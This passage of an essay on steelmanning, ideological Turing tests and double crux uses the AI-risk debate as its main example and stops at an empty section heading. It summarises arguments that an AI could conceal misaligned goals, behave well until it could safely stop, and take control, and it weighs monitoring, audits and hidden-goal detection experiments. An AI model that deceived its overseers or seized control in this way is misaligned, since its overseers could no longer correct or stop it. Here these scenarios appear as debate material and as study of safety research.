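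The researchers could also pay half of the participants for accuracy, as Waytz and colleagues did, but check the answers against measured facts instead of people's opinions of their own motives. If the money made no difference, people probably believe their portrayals, right or wrong. If it made their guesses more accurate, each side already half knows that some of what it says about the other is unfair.

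## Steelmanning and its critics

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument that you can construct, even if nobody on the other side has put it that way. People who mostly hear their opponents' worst arguments can use it to try to compensate. The practice spread from an online community that worries about AI, and some of that community's best-known members now tell people to stop doing it.

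### From charity to steelmanning

The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 to explain how we know whom a speaker is talking about. If someone makes several claims about "Caesar", Wilson suggested taking the name to mean whoever makes the largest number of those claims true. The following year W. V. Quine applied the principle to translation. He thought a translation was probably wrong if it implied that foreigners believed something extremely silly. Donald Davidson later argued that we can't understand anyone without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. All three were explaining how to find out what people mean, not how to improve it.

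Rationalists, as the people around LessWrong and similar blogs call themselves, wanted to go further. In 2008 the blogger Steven Kaas wrote that if you want to be on the right side of a dispute, you will refute your opponents' arguments, but if you are interested in truth, you "will fix your opponents' arguments for them". He compared this to fighting a monster and then the most horrible thing that anyone could build from its corpse. The word "steelman" caught on for this practice a few years later and has since reached law schools. A law teacher on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy recommends steelmanning to students, who tend to say that they understand the best arguments against their position and that those arguments are all bad.

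Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) clearly distinguishes charity, which resolves an ambiguity, from steelmanning, which deliberately edits an argument whether or not it is ambiguous. Suppose someone says that AI is going to take over. A charitable listener works out whether they mean the job market or the government. A steelmanner might decide that both claims are weak and instead answer the claim that companies will gradually hand AI more decisions than they can take back.

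People also use "charity" for responses that may be kind but don't interpret what the other person said. A commenter in *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* gives the example of replying to a vile remark with "let's pretend you never said that".

### How to build a steelman

There's no official method, but the usual advice comes to something like this:

1. Find the conclusion.
2. List the premises, including any that the speaker left out.
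3. Replace the weak premises with the best ones available that still support the conclusion.
4. Remove commitments that the conclusion doesn't need, such as dates and detailed scenarios.
5. Look for the strongest evidence for each premise that remains.

*How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman* describes a method called steelman solitaire, in which you write down the best version of an argument, then the best reply, then the best answer to that reply, and so on. This makes it a bit harder to stop as soon as your own side is ahead.

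People disagree about who decides which version of an argument is strongest. Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, thinks the steelmanner does, because the steelmanner is the one trying to learn something. Addison imagines disliking dogs and having a friend who recommends getting one to cheer up. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't persuade Addison, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. From that second point, Addison concludes that getting a cat would be a good idea.

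A commenter on a copy of *In favor of steelmanning* objected that it uses the word to mean almost the opposite of what they mean by it. To them, steelmanning means finding the assumptions that would make the other person's conclusion follow. That version is more useful in the AI dispute. Someone who turns "AI will kill everyone" into "AI needs better cybersecurity" may have had a good idea, but they haven't tested the original claim.

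### "AI will hate us", repaired

"AI will hate us" is a premise, and the unstated conclusion is that AI will kill us. The premise is the weak part of the argument because it requires a machine with something like human feelings. But its only role is to give the AI a motive, and another motive would do.

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger that the institute published in 2025, supplies one. The AI wants something unrelated to people, and treats us as builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The repaired argument has five premises, and they would object to each of them:

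| Premise | Support from MIRI | Objection from Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will go far beyond human ability. | AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to surpassing every human player in three days. | AI may well keep improving indefinitely, but people who use it will become more capable too. |
| 2. It will pursue long-term goals persistently. | Finishing a long and difficult task means finding a way round whatever gets in the way. | In the real world, agents trained to maximise a single goal over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous. |
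| 3. Its goals won't be the ones its developers intended. | Training shapes behaviour without reliably instilling goals. Evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who love junk food. | A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early tests. The main defences should lie outside the model anyway. |
| 4. Nearly any such goal gives it a reason to take control. | Resources help with almost every goal, and people might interfere or build a rival. | This rests on assumptions about AI systems that further research may refute. |
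| 5. It will be able to take control. | At a minimum, it would be like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as we do. | People can prevent AI from acquiring that much power. |

The conclusion is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, we should expect human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor care most about the fifth premise. They describe the worry as a chain in which greater capability gives AI more power, which leads to loss of control. Pessimists have mostly given up on breaking the first link, so they try to make sure an all-powerful AI would be friendly. Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the first link, and are sceptical that anyone could make a model reliably safe just by training it. Barnett and colleagues would object most to the third premise, since they think training an AI is more like raising a child.

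MIRI also concedes, before a hostile critic can bring it up, that a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times as fast can't invent things 10,000 times as fast. A car that goes 100 times as fast won't get your shopping done in a hundredth of the time, because you still have to wait in traffic and walk round the shop. MIRI expects a superintelligence to find ways to test less and plan more, as the designers of space probes do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiments on people and institutions to remain slow, because society won't let anyone speed them up much.

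The repaired argument doesn't depend on resentment, a particular date, or a specific way the AI would kill us. It also doesn't depend on MIRI's level of confidence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% if there is no strong policy response soon. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To get to 90%, they would have to give each premise about 98%. Soares thinks this kind of multiplication makes the risk look too low. But a 33% chance is still terrifying, and it is easier to defend than 90%.

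### "Nothing has gone wrong yet", repaired

The crude version of the optimists' case is that AI hasn't caused a catastrophe, so it won't. This is a poor inference, because the same reasoning would imply that people who are alive now will never die. To repair it, we need a reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

The premise isn't true either, at least if "nothing" is taken literally. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the harm done by flattering chatbots, including "AI psychosis", which took most observers by surprise. They insist that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along". They argue almost the opposite, that things do go wrong with AI, and that people notice and fix them before they become catastrophic.

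| Premise | Support from Narayanan and Kapoor | Objection from MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does good or harm when people use it, not when they develop it. | A new method has to become a product, and then people have to change how they work. | Building a superintelligence is dangerous in itself, and its developer would be among the victims. |
| 2. People adopt it slowly where mistakes are expensive. | Most software that predicts things like reoffending still uses decades-old statistics. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures. | AI can speed up AI research, and people underestimate exponential growth. |
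| 3. Systems that misbehave fail while the stakes are low, so people fix or drop them. | The careless self-driving car companies lost out, and the cautious Waymo leads the industry. | A capable AI would behave well until it could safely stop. |
| 4. People can keep control without first solving alignment. | They can audit and monitor AI, restrict its access and build in automatic cut-offs. | An AI too restricted to do harm would also be too restricted to be useful. |
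| 5. AI won't greatly surpass people with AI tools at the skills it would need to escape. | Trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in forecasting elections, for example. | Once AI can do something at all, it usually overtakes people soon afterwards. |

Optimists conclude that people will probably have the time and means to keep AI under control, and that governments shouldn't take drastic measures against a danger this speculative.

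*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay that shares some of the two men's policy conclusions, raises another objection to the second premise. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a change can start gradually and still be unlike earlier ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave a gap in their argument. They offer no probabilities and say they are describing the median outcome, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% could agree with them completely about the median. They call the danger from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero once we know more. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But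 a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and without those measurements a 2% chance would have justified quite a lot of preparation. A steelmanner answering the 10% pessimist would have to add a premise about how likely the worst outcomes are.

Comparing the steelmanned arguments reveals a disagreement that is missing from the caricatures "AI will hate us" and "nothing has gone wrong yet". Narayanan and Kapoor think a robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy some would soon be redesigned. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone will abuse power by watching them play a board game. The two sides disagree about whether an AI's behaviour in harmless situations predicts its behaviour when it could take over. This looks like a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute.

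On the other hand, neither repair required much invention, because MIRI and the two Princeton researchers had already written their arguments down. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* asks why anyone who finds an argument unconvincing should rebuild it when they could look up a stronger version. In the AI dispute, looking it up is usually better. Building your own makes more sense for an objection that nobody has fully developed.

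### The iron man

The law teacher's students risk making the other side's argument too weak, but people can also make it too strong. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call this the iron man fallacy.

Their earlier paper, *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, has a good example from American politics. In January 2012 the journalist Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had, and his spokesman interrupted the interview to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, though she was right. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. This was true, but a different and much better claim than Cantor's. By presenting it as what Cantor had meant, the blogger made Stahl look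 ignorant.

Aikin and Casey don't object to every improvement. A teacher who turns a student's muddled comment about the philosopher John Rawls into a proper objection is showing the student how to do it. They give four rough signs that improving an argument has become a mistake:

- The improved argument still isn't likely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Improving and answering it would take more time than there is, and other matters are more pressing.
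- Taking the speaker seriously will encourage more bad arguments.
- The improvement makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man.

(Aikin and Casey report on their blog, The Non Sequitur, that the philosopher James Freeman mostly agreed with them but thought their examples stank.)

Steelmanning could be unfair to Jerry Kaplan, who dismissed the idea of AI coming alive and turning on us. If a member of the public really believes that idea, and a pessimist replaces it with MIRI's argument, Kaplan will seem to have refuted something nobody thinks. The frightened member of the public did need an answer, though Kaplan would still be wrong to offer his as a reply to MIRI.

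The 33% version of MIRI's argument would also be an iron man if someone attributed it to MIRI. It is easier to defend partly because it leaves out what makes MIRI unusual. A reader who knew only that version might wonder why MIRI wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence research.

### Whose best version?

When we try to improve someone's argument, we can easily produce a version they think is worse. This is because we judge which premises are weak using our own assumptions, and those assumptions are often what the dispute is about.

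In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe Scott Alexander's reply to them as a good-faith effort that mostly talks past them. One point of confusion was their prediction about forecasting. Alexander answered that evolution on the African savanna had never selected people for their skill in forecasting contests, so there was no reason to think humans had reached the limit of that skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor had devoted a whole section to denying that biology sets the limit of human ability, which they think depends on the tools people have. They wondered whether Alexander thought they were saying that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections.

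They draw the sensible lesson that a statement taken out of its worldview can make its author seem clueless. Steelmanning could cause the same problem. If a pessimist tried to improve their case for them, the first thing to go would probably be the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, since that looks like the silliest part to a pessimist. But that claim is the reason they think people with AI tools can keep up with AI.

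Alexander's three attempts to steelman Tyler Cowen are a clearer failure. None included the benefits of AI or the danger of letting China develop it first, so all three were weaker than the essay he was answering.

The comments on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a later defence of the practice, include a plausible account of how this happens. Suppose someone writes a post about a belief they hold for five reasons. They leave out one because it seems too obvious to mention, and two more because the post is already long. The reader slightly misunderstands the remaining two and then strengthens them. The result can easily be weaker than the person's original case, and the steelmanner has no way of noticing.

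Holden Karnofsky, whose organisations have directed much of the funding for AI safety, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He found these versions very unsatisfying to deal with.

Steelmanning can also be condescending. Chana Messinger, commenting on Addison's post, described the implied message as "your version is bad and I can state your views better than you can". She liked Addison's suggestion to think of a steelman as fan fiction, because people who write fan fiction don't claim to know a story better than its author. Another commenter admitted to using steelmanning as a weapon, by repeatedly repairing a bad argument and showing that each version still fails. They said this wasn't very nice but could be powerful.

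### Bensinger's case against "charity"

Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote *The Problem*, brought several of these complaints together in a LessWrong post, *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He accepts that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but doesn't think it belongs in most arguments. He thinks people should mainly try to learn about the subject, look for cruxes, and understand the other person well enough to pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating a view as well as its supporters can.

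His main reason is that what someone believes is a question of fact, and steelmanning tempts people to treat it as a game in which every player deserves a fair number of points. Quietly replacing someone's mistake with a better idea also makes the mistake harder to notice and learn from.

He quotes Yudkowsky, who is harsher. Yudkowsky thinks people steelman when they suspect they are talking to somebody "as hapless as the media". That's a reasonable precaution if you've only read a bad newspaper article about quantum mechanics and don't want to reject the theory because of it. But he thinks that in a conversation with someone you respect, a steelman is usually weaker than their real argument. He makes an exception for people who say openly what they are doing, for example by explaining which version seems most plausible on their own assumptions, or by offering to grant the conclusion for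 a different reason and asking whether that's good enough to move on.

Bensinger considers the term "charity" even worse than "steelmanning", since a steelmanner at least admits to changing the argument. People use "charity" to mean finding out what someone really thinks, improving their argument or being nice about it, often without saying which. But the kindest interpretation isn't always the most accurate. When Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, a kind reader might have supposed that he meant only economic sanctions. That reading would have spared him some criticism, but it would have misrepresented his view.

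People can also use the word "charity" to deflect criticism. If a critic draws an absurd conclusion from what you wrote, you can call them uncharitable without explaining what you meant. Bensinger would rather people pursue two separate goals, staying civil and watching for their own tendency to make opponents look bad. He briefly worried that the vagueness of "charity" might be useful, because people can drop a false belief without much embarrassment by claiming they never quite held it, but he decided the word was bad anyway.

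This seems mostly right about the word, but less so about how much harm it does. In the comments on Bensinger's post, one reader had only seen people use "charity" harmlessly, to mean not being unfair, and asked for examples of the damage. Somebody described a debating website whose moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good, so they banned cynical arguments. On a site like that, nobody could have suggested that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get favourable regulation, or that investors play it down to avoid regulation. Both suggestions need evidence, but a debate has to allow people to make them.

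### The replies to Bensinger

In the most direct reply, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, fellow LessWrong writer Davis (2024) argues that Bensinger has it backwards. Davis usually wants to learn about the world rather than about other people's ideas of it. He couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and he thinks that's basically fine, because he has good reasons to doubt it and not enough time to learn how believers think. He also doesn't want critics to wait until they can describe his views perfectly before telling him what's wrong with them.

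Steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants to learn. If someone's criticism of your idea is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, you'd be foolish to refute the faulty one and stop there. Davis compares this to programming, where people constantly accept a colleague's suggestion with a few changes of their own and have no name for doing so.

The comparison is a good one, but a colleague can see the changes to a program and object to them, and someone can run the program to find out whether it works. Neither check is possible when someone steelmans an absent opponent's argument about superintelligence. Davis concedes that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes produce a worse argument than the original, and that they should then go back and show that they understand the original.

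Another commenter asked how you could steelman ideas you didn't understand. Davis replied that understanding comes in degrees. He said he can often follow what someone has written and learn something from it without being able to write it himself, and that he would say so if he didn't understand it at all.

Davis also complained about how the advice had changed. In 2008, Kaas recommended fixing other people's arguments because doing so helps find the truth. By 2017, Yudkowsky was reminding people that he and Karnofsky were both "on record" against steelmanning. Davis thought that sounded like an appeal to authority. That's a reasonable complaint about that one remark, though Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had both given reasons elsewhere.

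Some of the best evidence for steelmanning in conversation comes from a reader of Bensinger's post who spent over an hour arguing with a religious acquaintance that free will is compatible with a predictable universe. At the end, the acquaintance revealed that they already agreed in a sense, because they believed that people have free will and that God knows the future. They had been objecting to misleading wording. If the acquaintance had translated the reader's view into their own terms sooner, the two could have spent the hour on a real disagreement. But the translation worked because the reader was there to confirm it.

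### Positions and people

A commenter on Davis's post suggested that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people, and that distinction settles most of the argument. Someone deciding what to think about AI risk should want the best case on each side, even if nobody has ever made it. Likewise, a philosopher reviewing a bad paper should notice if a similar argument would have worked.

One reason to steelman the optimists in particular is that, as Nuño Sempere pointed out, no community has spent years developing their objections. A commenter on Bensinger's post proposed that pessimists should therefore steelman the doubts of generally reasonable people, even when those doubts seem to ignore well-known replies. The commenter also suggested paying reasonable sceptics to study the arguments in more depth, which would be more expensive but probably better, since a sceptic is less likely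 than a pessimist to lose motivation halfway through.

A steelman is the wrong tool for reporting what someone thinks. A journalist who improves Yudkowsky's argument misrepresents him, even if the intent is generous. Addison recommends telling people plainly when a version of an argument is your own. For example, it would be honest to introduce your version as "the best case I can think of for a pause", but not as "what pessimists believe".

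The mistake could matter a great deal in politics. A well-meaning official might steelman both camps by removing whatever seemed extreme, and conclude that MIRI, Narayanan and Kapoor could all accept moderate restrictions on the most powerful models. That compromise would be based on positions neither camp holds. MIRI thinks that only a worldwide halt would be enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting who can have powerful AI concentrates power and makes society less able to cope when something goes wrong.

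## Restating a view so that its holders accept it

The official could have avoided that mistake by sending each camp a summary of its own position and asking for corrections. People who steelman an argument judge the new version themselves, while Rapoport's rules, the ideological Turing test and double crux let the view's holders judge it, or at least object.

### Rapoport's rules

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and peace activist, described three ways of changing someone's mind in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. You can reward and punish people, which requires a lot of control over them. You can explain their beliefs as the product of hidden motives, which works only if they trust you completely. Or you can show them that you understand their position, so that they feel less need to defend it. Rapoport noticed that communists and anti-communists had each tried to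 expose the other's hidden motives. AI-risk optimists and pessimists do much the same when they bring up each other's salaries.

Rapoport took the third approach from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned it into four steps. The Marginalian (2014) quotes Dennett recommending them as "the best antidote" to the tendency to caricature an opponent. The wording is Dennett's own. He was working from memory of his correspondence with Rapoport, as Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out. The blogger Steele quotes the steps in full, and they come to this:

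1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points you agree on, especially any that most people wouldn't accept.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then say a word of criticism.

The first step guards against straw men. Listing points of agreement makes it harder to overestimate how far apart the two sides are. Mentioning something you have learned from the other person counters the assumption that they are ignorant, and it's hard to fake because you have to be specific. Criticism comes last because people who have already published a rebuttal have a reason to defend any misreading it was based on.

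Scott Alexander could have applied the rules to Tyler Cowen's argument in 2023. He might have emailed Cowen something like: "Nobody can foresee what AI will do, the stable period is ending whatever we choose, the benefits will probably outweigh the harm, and if America waits, China may get there first. So we should go ahead." Cowen would probably have accepted or corrected this summary. Alexander could then have agreed that alignment research deserves support and admitted that he hadn't thought enough about China. His comparison with an alien starship would have worked just as well, and he would have avoided a quarrel about whether he had read Cowen's essay properly.

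*Management Science* published an early objection alongside the paper in which Rapoport set out his principles. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) accepts the principles for individuals in favourable circumstances, but objects that Rapoport assumed both sides want to resolve their conflict. It adds that Rapoport hadn't followed his own rules when he commented on the critic's work. Its other objection is that people who answer to a constituency find it hard to concede anything, because some of their supporters will criticise every move. In the AI debate, Jensen Huang would have trouble telling Nvidia's shareholders what he had learned from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a campaigner whose donors consider Huang a menace would have similar trouble praising him. The rules are better suited to people without a constituency, such as many bloggers.

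Younis tested whether restating an opponent's case fairly impresses an audience. In three experiments with 200 people each, participants read short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it at all, and then gave the same argument for the other charity. On seven-point scales, participants rated speakers who misrepresented the case about 0.4 points less trustworthy and 0.7 points less reasonable than speakers who restated it accurately. But accurate restatement didn't improve ratings compared with no restatement, and misrepresentation didn't make the speaker's argument less persuasive.

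These results are mildly discouraging for anyone who hoped that fairness would win arguments. However, the participants were bystanders, and Rapoport and Dennett expected restating a view to help mainly when you want to persuade the person who holds it. The participants had also just read what the first speaker actually said. Most people who read an attack on AI-risk pessimists haven't just read the pessimists, so misrepresentation probably hurts the attacker less in that dispute than it did in the experiments.

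### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a post on Econlib (2011). He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan proposed to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

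Caplan added that the comparison has to match similar people, such as intellectuals with intellectuals, preferably within one field. For AI, that would mean comparing Geoffrey Hinton's imitation of an optimist with Yann LeCun's imitation of a pessimist, not with one by an anonymous account on X.

He also thought the test could help show who is right, arguing that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This seems doubtful, because people who find a view attractive have more reason to learn it properly. Severin Field's survey of researchers had the same problem.

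A test on AI risk could work like this:

1. Choose a fairly narrow group to imitate, such as machine-learning researchers who put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.
2. Recruit some real members, and some impostors with similar expertise who put it below 1%.
3. Ask everyone the same questions, and pay the impostors for each judge they fool.
4. Let other members of the group judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, ideally after asking follow-up questions.
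5. Swap the roles, so that pessimists have to pass as optimists.

The judges should come from the imitated group because outsiders may not recognise a sincere statement of the group's views. Commenting on Caplan's post, David Friedman recalled defending Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, to a friendly stranger in 1964. The stranger had clearly never heard the arguments and asked whether Friedman was defending Goldwater as a joke.

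Judges also shouldn't know who the impostors are. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes a libertarian blogger's early attempt to argue like a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, but they knew beforehand that he was a libertarian, and he thought this had made them wary.

### How to score it

The simplest design shows a judge two answers, one from a real holder and one from an impostor, and asks which is the impostor's. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. Suppose the judges are right in 26 of 40 trials, or 65%. The probability that guessers would do at least that well is the sum of their chances of getting exactly 26 right, exactly 27, and so on up to 40:

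P(26 or more) = [C(40,26) + C(40,27) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04

Here C(40,26) is the number of ways to choose which 26 of the 40 answers are right. Judges who were guessing would do this well only about 4% of the time, so these judges can probably tell the difference and the impostors have failed. They didn't fail badly, since they fooled the judges in 14 of the 40 trials.

A lower score wouldn't prove that the impostors had passed. If judges could spot impostors 60% of the time, they would reach 26 out of 40 in only about a third of such tests. Many people who don't imitate the other side very well would therefore pass a small test. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 40 judges all read the same impostor's answer, the result applies only to that answer, not to optimists or pessimists in general.

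What counts as a good score depends on the test's design. Caplan's chat room has one impostor among six people, so if 40 judges guessed at random, about seven would pick the impostor. If 26 did, the impostor would have done very badly.

### What happened when people tried it

It's unclear whether anyone has run a scored test of this kind on AI risk. Studies on other topics mostly suggest that people imitate their opponents better than one might expect.

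Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study in which 902 Americans had to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with about half lying about their party. Another 746 people each read 16 of the statements and guessed which were real. Both writers and readers could earn bonuses for doing well. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from fake ones. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

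A statistical program classified about 70% of the real and fake statements correctly, which means the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Readers also said "real" too often, so the impostors may have succeeded partly because their judges were trusting.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain to give three reasons for each side of a dispute about veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An opponent's imitation of a view passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. About 71% of the imitations passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, with hardly any difference between the two sides of each dispute.

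Comparing imitations with real reasons mattered. When Brand and colleagues instead required real holders to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed. But non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had written, rating them 4.49 out of 7 on average. AI-risk optimists would probably also be lukewarm about each other's arguments. A sceptic who thinks chatbots are overrated might rate Marc Andreessen's sincere arguments low, so it would be unfair to expect a pessimist's imitation of him to do better.

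Brand and colleagues also removed insults before anyone rated the reasons. One participant described opponents of vaccination as idiots who think they will become magnetic or have trackers in them. The raters saw only a polite first-person statement of those beliefs. This was a sensible way to hide who had written each reason, but it means the pass rates don't measure how often people caricature their opponents in unedited writing.

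People who passed were somewhat kinder about their opponents, but the difference was sometimes tiny. On Brexit, for example, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. People who said they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. So people who have argued about AI for years may still not know what the other side thinks.

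In a less encouraging study, *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against Barack Obama's health care law. According to Experimental History, they imitated the other side poorly. How well people do this probably depends heavily on the topic. Americans hear about Democrats and Republicans all the time, but many have never heard a careful AI-risk pessimist, and many researchers in Field's survey barely knew the pessimists' vocabulary.

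Taking an Ideological Turing Test can also change people's views. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Those who argued the opposite side became less hostile over the issue and shifted their own position, though these effects varied in how long they lasted. Anyone running the test on AI risk should therefore ask participants for their own risk estimates before it starts.

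### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches two people who want to find out why they disagree to look for a "double crux", a question whose answer would change one person's mind if it went one way and the other's if it went the other way. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about school uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is nonsense. If their views on uniforms depend on this, they can stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence about how pupils treat each other.

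CFAR breaks the method into five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do.
2. Make it specific, preferably by asking what someone should do in a particular case.
3. Look for cruxes separately, then compare lists.
4. Imagine each answer turning out to be true, and check whether you would really change your mind.
5. Repeat until you reach a question that you can research or test.

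Suppose Ana puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, and Ben puts it at 2%. Both would support a pause in training more capable models if they thought the risk was above 10%, so Ana wants a pause and Ben doesn't. When they compare their reasons, they find that both their views depend on whether developers could detect a dangerous goal that a model was hiding. They imagine an experiment in which one team secretly trains hidden goals into some models, and a second team tries to find those goals.

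At the fourth step, Ana imagines the second team succeeding and realises that she would still be worried, because the models might be no cleverer than the people checking them. So they change the experiment to use models much more capable than the checkers and their tools. Now both agree that the result would move them:

| | Risk now | If the checkers find most of the hidden goals | If they don't |
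|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 8% | 24% |
| Ben | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Ana and Ben will both want a pause if the checkers fail, and neither will want one if the checkers succeed. They would still disagree about the size of the risk.

The figures also have to be consistent with how likely each person thinks the checkers are to succeed. Ana's figures imply that she gives them a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 24% = 20%. Ben's imply 90%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If Ana said that the checkers would almost certainly fail, and that their failure would raise her estimate to 40%, her current estimate should already be near 40%.

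Real disagreements are rarely this neat. CFAR admits that it hasn't worked out exactly how people find cruxes, and that someone may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. In *Double Crux*, a version from CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels the material "Preliminary/tentative".

CFAR suggests existential risk as a suitable subject for double crux, but the method requires good faith, and CFAR warns that an angry opponent may take a question about their underlying reasons as a trap. Dan, a CFAR staff member, listed some disagreements that double crux should suit especially well, such as whether to revive LessWrong or build a new site, and what two co-founders should prioritize at their start-up. People in those disputes mostly want the same thing and already trust each other, unlike Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

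### What an accepted restatement doesn't prove

People can imitate a view without understanding it. A reader of the Experimental History study pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and thought a paragraph wasn't very different. An optimist could memorise a few remarks about instrumental convergence and paperclips. Follow-up questions make this kind of imitation harder, which is a good reason to prefer Caplan's chat room to a short essay. The Experimental History data date from 2019, before ChatGPT. An impostor taking a written test now could have a chatbot write the answers, and the judges would then be measuring how well the chatbot understands pessimists.

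Imitation is also difficult when a side has no agreed view. A judge from MIRI might take an uncertain pessimist like Alexander for an obvious impostor and find an optimist who had learned MIRI's argument from its website far more genuine. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing a narrow group and checking how often judges accept its real members, but then the result applies only to that group.

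Rapoport's first step has a different weakness. It gives the opponent a veto over the restatement. People tend to like flattering restatements, and may reject an accurate one that includes something they regret. A critic shouldn't have to leave out Yudkowsky's willingness to see data centres bombed to get his approval. If critic and opponent disagree about a restatement, they still have to settle it by checking the published text.

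Even a perfect restatement may not bring agreement. Democrats and Republicans can state each other's views well enough to pass as members of the other party and still vote for their own. The method remains useful because people who understand each other can at least argue about their actual disagreements.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | What it measures | Caricature it catches best |
|---|---|---|---|
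| Rapoport's rules | A few messages and one willing opponent | Whether that person accepts your account of their view | Straw men |
| Ideological Turing test | Dozens of participants, blind judging and preferably prizes | Whether you can pass as a member of a group | Hollow men, and stereotypes about what a group believes |
| Double crux | Hours of conversation between two people who trust each other | Which question two people's disagreement depends on | Weak men, because each person can say which arguments don't matter to them |

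Rapoport's first step gives most writers the most benefit for their effort. It would have caught Alexander's mistake about Cowen and Steven Pinker's mistake about Stuart Russell, without any statistical expertise. But it wouldn't have stopped Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu from treating one book by Yudkowsky and Soares as the view of a whole field, because Yudkowsky and Soares could have approved every word of the summary. To avoid that mistake, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu would have needed to ask other pessimists too.

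Someone who claims that a whole group doesn't understand the other side should be willing to pay for an ideological Turing test. None of the methods can check an accusation about motives, however. A pessimist could imitate Andreessen perfectly and still not know whether Andreessen's investments affect his beliefs.

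## What happened when the two sides worked together

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had optimists and pessimists restate each other's views and look for cruxes together. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules both sides accept in advance. It followed the institute's Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had hardly changed each other's minds. One popular explanation was that they had never properly understood each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the new project. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a paper on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

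### Who took part

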